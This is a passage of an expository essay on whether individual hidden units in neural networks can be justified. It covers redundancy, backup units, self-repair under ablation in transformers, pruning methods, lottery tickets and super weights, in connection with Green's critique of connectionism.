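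Berkeley's example is a network that he, Michael Dawson, David Medler and others analysed in 1995. It had learned, among other things, to judge whether simple arguments were valid. They found that it was sensitive to each problem's main connective, such as "or" or "if … then", and had developed rules that often closely resembled the textbook rules of natural deduction. Green says that nobody can characterise the hidden units of LOGINET2 in logical terms. Berkeley's result doesn't prove Green wrong about LOGINET2, because the two networks had different tasks, but it counts against any general assumption that a trained network's solution to a logic problem must be opaque.

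Berkeley's condition requires showing what all networks do, which one network can't establish. Even if the condition held, the posit would be sensitivity to a property such as the main connective, which a single unit might detect in one network and several units might detect jointly in another.

### Whether more constraints would fix the units

French and Cleeremans (1999) think Green neglects the need to specify a model's level. They also expect that as researchers constrain a network's function in more detail, those constraints will determine its size, connections and learning rules. If so, the choice between 325 and 326 units is arbitrary only because we don't yet know enough.

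How far this works depends on what we count as function. In Green's five-unit network, C and D pass on the sums they receive, so one hidden unit can replace both. If this unit has a weight of 1.07 from A and 0.61 from B, and a weight of 1 to the output unit E, then E receives 1.07 if only A is on, 0.61 if only B is on and 1.68 if both are on, as before. The two networks would give the same output even if A and B could take any values. So we couldn't tell whether there are one or two hidden units from how the output depends on the input, however detailed our description of that relationship.

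Damage could distinguish the two networks. If we remove D from the original network, E still comes on when both inputs are on, whereas E never comes on if we remove the smaller network's only hidden unit. French and Cleeremans therefore have a better case if function includes how the system breaks down or learns, as well as its normal outputs.

They also have a better case for networks with S-shaped activation functions. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992, for one such function and a single hidden layer, that two networks with no superfluous units can agree on every possible input only if their hidden units are the same apart from their order and sign changes that cancel out. So complete knowledge of the input-output function would fix the units of the smallest network that computes it. But psychologists have only noisy measurements of people's responses to a limited number of items, and many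 different networks can fit those about equally well. Even complete knowledge of the function wouldn't guarantee that people use the smallest network.

### Reading units as neurons

Green's own solution is to treat units literally as models of neurons, provided that they work as neurons do. Existing units are far from meeting this condition. Green cites Francis Crick and Chisato Asanuma, who in 1986 listed five properties that connectionist units typically have and neurons rarely or never do, and two that neurons have and units rarely do.

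Many connectionists hesitated to accept this interpretation. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton wrote that their models seem closer to the brain's physiology than other models, but that this isn't their main appeal. Smolensky wanted to keep the question of neural counterparts open, while insisting that his level of description is significantly closer to the neural level than symbolic models are. Green asks how Smolensky measures this closeness.

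A modeller can say instead that each unit stands for a small circuit of neurons, which could do things that a single neuron can't. Green answers that the modeller then has to find evidence for such circuits. In 2001 he added that this proposal would help symbolic models just as much. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that small groups of idealised neurons can compute logical functions, so someone defending a grammar rule could claim that a circuit carries it out.

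The commentators were divided on the neural reading. Goldsmith counts O'Brien (1998), in *The role of implementation in connectionist explanation*, among those who favoured Green's recommendation. Goldsmith himself rejects it, relying on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the algorithm a system follows and the physical machinery that implements it. He argues that connectionist explanations are about the algorithm, and that facts about the brain can inform them, but connectionist modellers are no more obliged to include those facts than symbolic modellers are. He would think this style of computation worth studying even if it were completely artificial and were called the "Von Brain machine".

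Goldsmith can say this because he doesn't treat units as posits. Someone who does, but refuses to identify them with neurons, must still explain what they stand for in order to answer Green.

The philosopher Jon Opie offered a compromise in his commentary. Scientists routinely idealise, for example by treating surfaces as frictionless or planets as perfect spheres. They sometimes include purely fictional properties in a model, but can still be realists about the rest of it. On this view, a unit could be an idealised neuron, with some properties that real neurons have and others that are convenient fictions.

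Green doesn't object to idealisation as such, but he thinks that connectionists must eventually put back the properties they have left out. He also finds it hard to see how a realist can be content with a model that has important parts that are pure fiction. A realist who believes those parts are false should want to remove them in the long run.

Opie had drawn on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, and Green replies that her position is less realist than Opie makes it. In one of her examples, a diagram of a laser leaves out the walls of the housing, which reduce the strength of a real laser's oscillations, and has a box marked "damping" instead. The box helps physicists get the right solutions without showing how the damping happens. Cartwright accepts such fictions, but on Green's reading she still expects some of a model's properties to be real, since otherwise nobody could tell what it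 was a model of. Opie expects this too, so both sides need a list of the properties that units share with neurons. Green complains that connectionists have never committed themselves to one.

The most troublesome item on any such list is that a connectionist unit can excite some units and inhibit others. Green notes that networks typically fail to learn and generalise properly without this ability, which suggests that it is more than a harmless simplification.

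However, the finished network doesn't strictly need units with both effects, at least if activations are never negative. A modeller can replace each such unit with two that receive the same input, one with only the excitatory outgoing connections and the other with only the inhibitory ones, and the network's outputs will be exactly the same. This doesn't answer Green's point about learning, because training might never produce the new network. Also, a network of 326 units could grow to as many as 652, and many of the original units would each have stood for a pair of neurons.

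## How a network comes to work without a given unit

Green guessed that a network would probably do just as well without unit 123, but he didn't explain how. This can happen in several ways, and two networks small enough to check by hand illustrate the main difference between those ways.

### Duplicates and backups

In the *duplicates* example, the input x is 0 or 1 and three hidden units copy it, so h1 = h2 = h3 = x. The output is min(1, h1 + h2), which always equals x, and h3 is not connected to it.

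In the *backup* example, x is again 0 or 1, but there are only two hidden units. One copies the input, so h1 = x. The other makes up any shortfall, so h2 = max(0, x − h1). The output is h1 + h2. As long as h1 works, h2 is 0 for both inputs. If someone sets h1 to 0, h2 becomes equal to x and the output stays the same.

With x = 1, removing units by setting them to zero gives these outputs:

| Units set to zero | Duplicates | Backup |
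|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | no such unit |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one of the three units from the duplicates network has no effect. But h3 is idle, because it contributes nothing whatever the other units do, while h1 and h2 are redundant, because each contributes but either is enough without the other. All three units always have the same activity, so their activity can't be used to tell h1 from h3. To do that, an experimenter has to remove h2 first. Removing h1 then turns the output off, while removing h3 still does nothing. Because removing h1 or h2 alone has no effect, a method that credited each unit with the effect of its removal would give them no credit.

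To prove by removal alone that a unit is idle, we would have to test it after removing every combination of the other units. There are four combinations for h3, but 2^325, or about 7 × 10^97, for unit 123 in a network of 326 units.

Replacing a unit's activity with its average sometimes works better than setting it to zero. If x is 1 half the time, each unit in the duplicates network averages 0.5. With x = 0, setting h1 to 0.5 raises the output to 0.5, whereas setting h3 to 0.5 changes nothing. But h2 in the backup network averages 0, so for that unit the two methods are identical.

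*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part even if we also know how sensitive the output is to each. We can see this by adding a unit d = max(0, x − 1) to the backup network and adding its activity to the output. For inputs of 0 and 1, d and h2 are both 0. Removing either doesn't change the output, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. But if we remove h1 when x is 1, h2 rises to 1 and d stays at 0.

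### How spare units arise

The simplest reason a network can work without a given unit is that modellers often give it more units than its task needs. *Frivolous Units* (2019) distinguishes units that a network can lose from units that duplicate others, and builds wide networks out of narrow ones to show that a unit can have one property without the other. A unit can also have both. If we copy a unit and give the copy outgoing weights of zero, the copy duplicates another unit and the network can lose it.

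But a network with two copies of a unit can't always work without one of them. Suppose a unit sends 1.5 to an output unit with a threshold of 1.0. If we replace it with two copies that send 0.75 each, the output unit still turns on, but it turns off if we remove either copy. If each copy sends 1.5, the output unit stays on when we remove one. The total input must exceed the threshold by enough to cover the loss of a copy. It does in the duplicates example, where h1 + h2 is 2 and 1 would be enough.

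*Frivolous Units* also points out that circuits of different complexity can compute similar functions, so a wide network can compute nearly the same function as a narrow one without having any spare units. As with Green's five-unit network, a smaller network's success therefore doesn't show that the larger one has spare units.

Training can also produce near-copies of a unit without anyone designing them. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of networks that classify images. If the layer was wide enough, its units tended to split into groups whose members carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. This happened only when the networks made no errors on their training examples and were trained with regularisation, meaning some measure against overfitting.

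Noisy copies are useful because averaging them reduces the noise. If each unit's noise has typical size s, the average of m units has noise of about s/√m. Every unit helps, but each matters less in a larger group. Losing one unit of four raises the noise by 15 per cent, while losing one of 64 raises it by less than 1 per cent.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 512 or 1,024 units. Above a certain size, a random subset of those units performed about as well as a network trained with a last hidden layer of that size. Removing units from a trained network and training a smaller one are separate tests of Green's claim, and here they gave similar results, though only for the last layer.

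Some units that look like duplicates are not identical. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found 105 units that all seemed to mark the beginning of a sequence. Some of these units may have been useful only earlier in training, or they may respond alike to common features of text but differently to rare ones. Very few units had nearly identical weights, which favours the second explanation. If it is right, a unit may seem dispensable only because the test didn't include the inputs for which the network needs it.

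A distributed code can make a unit dispensable without any copies of it. In Hinton and colleagues' word network, each element of the meaning of "cat" needed input from all five of the word's middle units, so losing any one of them wiped out the meaning. If we lower the requirement to four out of five, the network still works after losing any one unit, but with the same numbers as before, the chance that a wrong element gets through rises from about 5 in a million to about 260 in a million. That is still low enough to be acceptable. After losing one unit, however, the network needs all of the other four.

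Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing units. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes the method, which turns off a random half of the hidden units on each training example. The aim is to stop a unit from becoming useful only in combination with several specific others.

Dropout favours duplicate units. If it removes each unit half the time, an answer that depends on a single unit has that unit working on only half the training examples. If the answer needs two units together, both are working on only a quarter of the examples. If either of two copies is enough, at least one is working on three quarters of them, and with three copies the figure is seven eighths. Training therefore favours networks in which losing a unit does little harm. The modeller intends a network trained this way to keep working without unit 123, so the fact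 that it does so doesn't show that the unit does nothing.

### Direct and total effects

Removing h1 leaves h2's activity unchanged in the duplicates network but changes it in the backup network. Researchers call such a response self-repair if it happens without retraining. They measure it by subtracting the direct effect of removing a part from the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other part keeps its original activity. The total effect is the change in the output when later parts can respond.

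| Removal, with x = 1 | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 in the duplicates network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 in the duplicates network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 in the backup network | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 in the backup network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison shows that h1 normally produces the output in the backup network, even though removing it leaves the final output unchanged. The comparison doesn't help with the duplicates, because h1 and the idle h3 get the same scores.

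Most of the evidence about self-repair comes from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each contains several heads that work in parallel. The MLP layers between them contain ordinary hidden units, called neurons in this literature. A head is much larger than a hidden unit because it outputs a list of numbers rather than a single one, so a result about heads or layers may not hold for units.

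Apart from a final rescaling, each logit is the sum of what the network's parts add to it, so researchers can calculate a part's direct effect from its own output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the actual change minus the change expected from the direct effect, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

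### Backup heads and layers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They were studying how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found three heads that copy the right name to the output, and called them name movers. To remove all three, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages taken over sentences that contained three unrelated names. Before the removal, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. Removing the heads reduced this gap by only 5 per cent.

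After the removal, other heads affected the output directly, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. The term "backup" therefore describes what these heads do after the removal, and they may have other functions when the model is intact.

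Gong and colleagues used the same heads to test whether removing one part at a time can find backups. They ranked every head except the three name movers by the effect of removing it, and checked how often a backup head ranked above another head. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and removal from the intact model gave 60 per cent. When they ranked heads by how much their effect *grew* after they removed the name movers, the figure was 94 per cent. It fell to about 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. So the backups became important because those particular heads were missing.

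Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained the model to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, which had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a whole layer at a time, rather than single heads, by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

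In the examples studied, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to add more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce that logit, reduced it less. Together, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. At layer 23, the response grew with the size of the loss, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

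Dropout is not necessary for a network to come to work without a given unit, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that keep working when this happens.

### Repair without a repair mechanism

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models and measured the effects on a large sample of ordinary text (1 million tokens for Pythia-1B). Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it.

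Part of the repair came from the final rescaling, in which the model divides its running total by a number proportional to the total's length. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, and no other part responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect of the removal

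Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling recovers 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, even though the rest of the model works the same as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they warn that this figure is only a rough guide.

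Individual hidden units also account for some of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the unit's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 units in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. But the helpful units varied with the text. For a head in a smaller model, no unit was among the ten most helpful for more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

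A unit of this kind pushes against the right answer in the intact model, and after the damage it helps only by pushing less. It would therefore be odd to say that the unit is there as a backup.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the running total is a guess at the answer, and many layers reduce whatever error remains. In the backup example, h2 does this, since x − h1 is the remaining error. A network could follow this rule all the time and survive the loss of h1 with no special provision for damage. As evidence, they found heads that did less when they received an extra copy of their own output. They also mention, as evidence against the hypothesis, that some heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

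Self-repair could also be an artefact of putting a model into a state it would never normally reach. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing the removal of a block of layers with meaningless disturbances of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on the disturbance's size, which makes an artefact less likely, at least in that model.

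### Gradual responses and larger models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts which seem to switch on after damage were responding all along. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each, one or two hidden units accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing these core units, the researchers changed their signal by degrees. They set a dose λ to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no information about truth, and −1 for the signal that the opposite statement would produce. They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later part, most of which were single units or similarly small:

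contribution = baseline + slope × λ

If a part switched on at some level of damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core units' signal. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. One unit in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict in the intact model and came to support it as the researchers reversed the core signal.

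However, a straight line doesn't prove that a part was active before the damage. In the backup example with x = 1, gradually lowering h1 from 1 to 0 also produces a straight line, h2 = 1 − h1, even though h2 starts out inactive. The evidence that many of these parts were already active comes from the intact models, where Ahmad and colleagues measured their opposition. The researchers had also selected the parts for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", and all four models did the same task. Their result explains compensation in that task well, but it doesn't show that the more erratic self-repair in ordinary text has a single cause.

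The amount of self-repair also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve names in six models from the Pythia family, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the same direct loss of 0.5 logits, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 in the smallest model (410 million parameters) but only about 0.12 in the largest (12 billion). The smallest model therefore did slightly better than before the heads were removed.

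The small model copes better with damage to its retrieval heads, partly because it has heads that normally take about 1.1 logits away from the right answer, compared with 0.2 in the large model. Damaging the retrieval heads weakens this opposition, which offsets more of the damage in the small model. Its other heads also compensate more. So although extra units can give a network spare capacity, we can't assume that a bigger network will cope better with the loss of a given part.

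### Measuring redundancy among units

In an early attempt to count redundant units in language models, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) recorded the activity of 9,984 "neurons" in BERT and grouped those whose activity rose and fell together. They kept one neuron from each group and trained new classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. They could discard 85 per cent of the neurons in BERT, and 92 per cent in a similar model, XLNet, without lowering average accuracy.

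The study showed only that much of the information was available in several places, not that BERT would still run with 85 per cent of its hidden units missing. The "neurons" were the individual numbers in each layer's output, not the hidden units inside the MLP layers, and the new classifiers could learn to use whatever neurons remained. The same caution applies to a 2023 finding, summarised in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025), that keeping only a random selection of a middle layer's neurons hardly lowers accuracy on later tasks.

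More recent studies have silenced units in the working model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified small sets of neurons that ruin a language model's performance when removed together. In two small Llama models, removing any single neuron from the set, or any of the smaller combinations tested, did not cause a collapse. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed these models' most important units.

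In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for hidden units that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group they found resembles the duplicates example. After the word "an", its six units, each in a different layer, promote words that begin with a vowel.

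Shilov and colleagues tested a group of six units on 8,000 passages ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing all six units produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually made almost no difference. They then kept only the six and four other units, each of which ranked among the most important for more than a fifth of all the texts. Silencing the rest of the 86,016 hidden units in those layers produced a median divergence of only 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage, which they call "redundant voting".

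If unit 123 were one of these six, Green would be right that the model does just as well without it, but wrong that there is no particular reason for it. It would help to make a vowel follow "an", which the model fails to do when all six are missing. We would still have no reason to expect exactly six such units, or anything like them in a person's head.

It isn't clear how many units belong to groups like this. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups, but on new text these accounted for the contribution of even one layer in only about 10 per cent of cases. The other cases may depend on larger groups or on groups the method missed.

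## Shrinking a network until its units are needed

Green concedes that removing units must hurt a network at some point, though modellers usually use networks well above that size. He also notes the risk of a version of the sorites paradox. In the original paradox, taking one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, so repeating the step eventually leaves a heap with no sand. Similarly, if a network always did as well with one unit fewer, a network of 326 units would do as well with none.

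If unit 123 lacks a justification because the network has units to spare, a modeller could remove the spare ones. Once the network is so small that removing any one unit would make it fail, each unit has the justification that the network doesn't work without it. This sounds like the justification for Berwick's grammar rule ATTACH-NOUN.

The sorites paradox is a problem for this remedy. Suppose a network reads words aloud with 95 per cent accuracy, and each unit we remove lowers its accuracy by a twentieth of a percentage point. If we require at least 90 per cent, we can remove a hundred units, and then we need every unit that is left. But the next unit contributes no more than the first one we removed, and we need it only because we set the minimum at 90 per cent.

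### Estimating what a unit is worth

Engineers were removing spare units long before Green wrote, mostly to make networks faster and better at handling new examples. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, also hoped to understand networks this way. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, quotes their complaint that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". Their method trains a network until it performs well enough, estimates how much each unit matters, removes the least important ones, and repeats the cycle. They call a unit's importance its relevance:

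relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

In Green's five-unit network, hidden units C and D together make the output unit E copy input A. If we count an error whenever E differs from A, the intact network makes no errors in its four cases. The network makes two errors without C and one without D, so the relevance of C is 2 and that of D is 1.

Measuring this directly means running all the examples again for every unit. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe the shortcut. Mozer and Smolensky multiply each unit's activity by a gate, α, before it reaches the next units. The unit works normally if α is 1 and has no influence if α is 0. They then estimate the relevance from how steeply the error *E* changes as α starts to fall from 1:

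relevance ≈ −∂*E*/∂α, at α = 1

One backward pass, similar to the one in backpropagation, computes this slope for every unit. But the slope measures the effect of weakening a unit slightly, which may poorly predict the effect of removing it. In Green's network, E has a step function, so turning C down by 1 per cent doesn't change E, and the estimated relevance of C is 0 instead of 2.

Smooth units can cause a similar problem. If a unit contributes 0.3 to an output that is exactly right, the squared error is 0.09 × (1 − α)². Removing the unit raises the error to 0.09, but the slope at α = 1 is zero. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this by using absolute instead of squared errors in their estimate.

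### Deleting weights

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the squared error and used its curvature. They deleted single weights instead of whole units, though a unit loses all its influence once every weight leading out of it is gone. They define a weight's saliency as the change in error that deleting it would cause. To estimate it, they start from the standard approximation for small changes δ in the weights:

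change in error = Σ *g*ᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ *h*ᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ *h*ᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (for *i* ≠ *j*) + higher terms

Here *g*ᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight *i*, *h*ᵢᵢ is its curvature, and *h*ᵢⱼ measures how changes in two weights interact. Three assumptions reduce this to the second term. Training has finished, so the slopes are zero. Weights don't interact, so deleting several costs the sum of what each costs alone. And the higher terms are small enough to ignore. Deleting a weight *w* means changing it by −*w*, which gives

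saliency = ½ × *h* × *w*²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 10 therefore has a saliency of 1.25, while a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2. Deleting the smallest weights first would remove the more important one.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted error was accurate for about the first 800 deletions, after which the interactions became too important to ignore. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60 per cent, with almost no change in performance on old and new examples.

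They also removed an entire layer from an earlier network with about 10,000 parameters. The squared error on new digits rose by 50 per cent, but the network misclassified slightly fewer of them. Whether the layer was useful therefore depends on how performance is measured.

The assumption that weights don't interact is the problem for anyone who wants to justify individual parts, because it ignores that one part can replace another. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, each 0.5, and should equal 1. Each weight has a saliency of 0.25, which is correct if we delete it and leave the other alone. But if we let the other weight grow to 1, the deletion doesn't increase the error.

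In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork account for interactions between weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, calculates how much the error would rise if a weight were deleted and all the others were adjusted as well as possible. When it deletes a weight, it also makes that adjustment. They found strong interactions in every problem they examined.

One experiment compared three ways of choosing a weight to delete from a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or. The first was to delete the smallest weight, the second to delete the weight with the lowest saliency, and the third to delete the weight whose removal increased the error least once the other weights were adjusted. Each method led to a different deletion, and only the third left a network that could still solve the problem. After either of the other deletions, further retraining did not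 bring the error to zero.

The same method reduced a network for one benchmark task from 39 weights to 4 with no loss of accuracy. In another task, it left 14 of 58 weights, and Hassibi and Stork considered the resulting network simple enough for other researchers' methods to recover the logical rules that had generated the data. This is good evidence for the modest claim that shrinking a network can make it easier to find out what the remaining parts do.

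### Lottery tickets

Small networks of the kind that pruning produces were hard to train from scratch, which gave modellers a reason to train a large network first and then discard most of it. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that this difficulty depends on the network's initial weights.

They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to the random values they had had before training. They then trained the reduced network and repeated the process, deleting about 20 per cent of the remaining weights each time. One of their networks classified handwritten digits and began with 266,000 weights. How far they could shrink it depended on the criterion:

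| Criterion for the reduced network | Weights remaining |
|---|---|
| Learns fastest | 21 per cent |
| Is most accurate on new digits | 13.5 per cent |
| Is about as good as the original | 3.6 per cent |

Frankle and Carbin use the term "winning ticket" for a reduced network that learns as well as the original. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, the network lost accuracy once about a fifth of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets kept their accuracy until about 3 per cent remained. So the pattern of connections doesn't explain the success by itself, and whether a connection survives depends partly on its random starting weight.

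These results complicate Green's remark that modellers use extra units to speed up learning and improve generalisation. The winning tickets learned faster than the full network and generalised better, but Frankle and Carbin had to train the full network to find them. They conjecture that a large network is easier to train because it contains more subnetworks, any of which might have a lucky start. If so, modellers have a reason to start with many spare units but no reason to include any particular one.

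Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, studied three components of the procedure and found that each could vary substantially without changing the overall results. So more than one rule for choosing which weights to keep can work, and different rules may keep different weights.

### A few indispensable parts in language models

Large language models also have spare weights. Jaiswal and others reported in 2023 that 30 to 50 per cent of the weights in pretrained transformers could be removed without any retraining, but that performance collapsed when more were removed. But Yu and others reported in 2025 that removing even a single weight, of a kind they called super weights, can ruin a model.

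Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag confirmed this in five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). When they set the super weights of OLMo-7B to zero, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the model had practically lost the ability to predict text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a model that has become very bad at producing text can often still pick the best of four answers.

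In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the largest weights to zero, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose those weights by size and didn't use the original method of finding super weights, which looks for unusual spikes of activity, so they may have missed super weights in those models.

The super weights in these models are on connections leading out of hidden units in the MLP layers. Silencing the hidden unit at the start of such a connection would also remove the super weight's effect. So these models very likely contain a few essential hidden units among many thousands that are dispensable.

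It would be hard to justify such a unit in Green's sense this way. Without ATTACH-NOUN, nouns go unattached but the rest of the grammar still works, whereas a model without its super weights gets much worse at predicting text in general. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so their function doesn't seem tied to any particular subject matter.

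Single attention heads can be almost as important, though a head is much larger than a hidden unit. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's average score on 13 tests from 70.3 to 29.1. The model's score in school mathematics fell from 78.5 to 1.2 and its scores on two programming tests fell to zero, but it was as good at rhyming as before. The damage was selective, but knowing which abilities were affected isn't enough to say what the head does, which would take further study.

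### Different runs keep different units

In most of these cases, a part was already indispensable in the trained model, before any pruning. The remedy relies on units that become indispensable only after others are removed, and which units those are can depend on where the pruning starts.

In the backup network described earlier, hidden unit h1 copies the input, and h2 makes up any shortfall. Removing either one alone leaves the output correct, so both have a relevance of zero, which gives a pruning method no basis for removing one before the other. If it removes h1, which had been producing the whole output, then h2, which had been silent, becomes necessary and so counts as justified.

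Retraining adds to the problem. In Green's five-unit network, we can remove either hidden unit if we increase the weight from the other one to E, which turns on when its input exceeds 1.0:

| Hidden unit kept | New weight to E | Input to E, only A on | Input to E, only B on | Input to E, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.2 (was 1.5) | 1.10 (on) | 0.66 (off) | 1.76 (on) |
| D | 3.0 (was 0.8) | 1.20 (on) | 0.60 (off) | 1.80 (on) |

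Both reduced networks copy A correctly, and each fails if its last hidden unit is removed. Two modellers who started from the same trained network could therefore end up with different units, and each could say that the network fails without theirs.

Each network, however, has one hidden unit that responds more strongly to A than to B. If many pruning runs on a model of reading all left a unit with the same role, that would be a reason to think the task requires that role, at least for networks of that kind. Such a result would support a claim about a type of unit, and to establish it, someone would have to work out what the surviving units do.

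Pruning is less useful for explaining the original network. Retraining and Optimal Brain Surgeon both change the remaining weights, so the reduced network may reach its answers in a different way. The network no longer needs D after we raise C's weight to 2.2, but this doesn't tell us what C and D each contributed before.

### Needed units without a job

If retraining isn't allowed, Green's five-unit network can't be made smaller, because removing either hidden unit breaks it. So both would count as justified under the remedy.

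But it is hard to name a role for either C or D. Both respond to A and B, in slightly different proportions, and both push E in the same direction. The most we can say for D is that when only A is on, C contributes 0.75, which is 0.25 short of E's threshold, and D makes up the difference.

That depends on E as much as on D. If we lower E's threshold from 1.0 to 0.7, the intact network still copies A, since E receives 1.07 with A alone, 0.61 with B alone and 1.68 with both. The network now also works without D, since E then receives 0.75, 0.45 and 1.20 in the same three cases. D's weights, its activity and the network's task have not changed, but D is no longer necessary.

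A unit in an unpruned network can also have a job that we can name. Berkeley's example is hidden unit 8 in his logic network, which had ten hidden units and learned from 576 arguments. The unit's average activity was 0.03 for the 192 arguments whose first premise contained "or", 0.11 for the 192 with "if … then", and 0.82 for the 192 with "not both … and". Berkeley concludes that the unit detects the connective.

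Hidden unit 3 in the same network was harder to label. It was nearly inactive for 456 of the arguments, which had no definite feature in common, and its other levels of activity depended on complicated relations between the parts of an argument. Berkeley recorded the units' activity but didn't remove any units, so these results don't show whether the network could do without either one.

### Twenty-two units and twenty-one

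Even if every pruning run kept the same units and each unit had a clear role, a psychologist might not want a network with no spare units. Thomas considers a model very probably useless if it works with 22 hidden units but fails with 21, and pruning a network until it needs every unit is meant to produce such a model.

The modeller therefore faces an objection whether or not the network has units to spare. Green sees no reason for any particular unit in a network with spare ones, while Thomas suspects that the success of a network without them depends on the exact number of units, which nobody can justify.

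The modeller could reply that if 22 came from a fixed pruning procedure instead of being chosen arbitrarily, it might indicate how hard the task is. But the procedure still needs a rule for when to stop, and Hassibi and Stork point out that theirs doesn't supply one. In Frankle and Carbin's digit network, stopping at the fastest learner would leave about six times as many weights as stopping at the smallest network that matched the original. A psychologist would need evidence about people to choose between these stopping rules.

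A network without spare units would also lose the tolerance for damage that helped make networks attractive as models of the mind. In his 2001 article, Green recounts that symbolic programs tended to crash after minor damage, while people with brain damage usually keep many of their abilities. Connectionist networks were more like people in this respect, because their performance declined gradually as they lost connections. Green's five-unit network would be a poor model of someone who can still read most words after a stroke, since it no longer copies A correctly if either hidden unit is missing.

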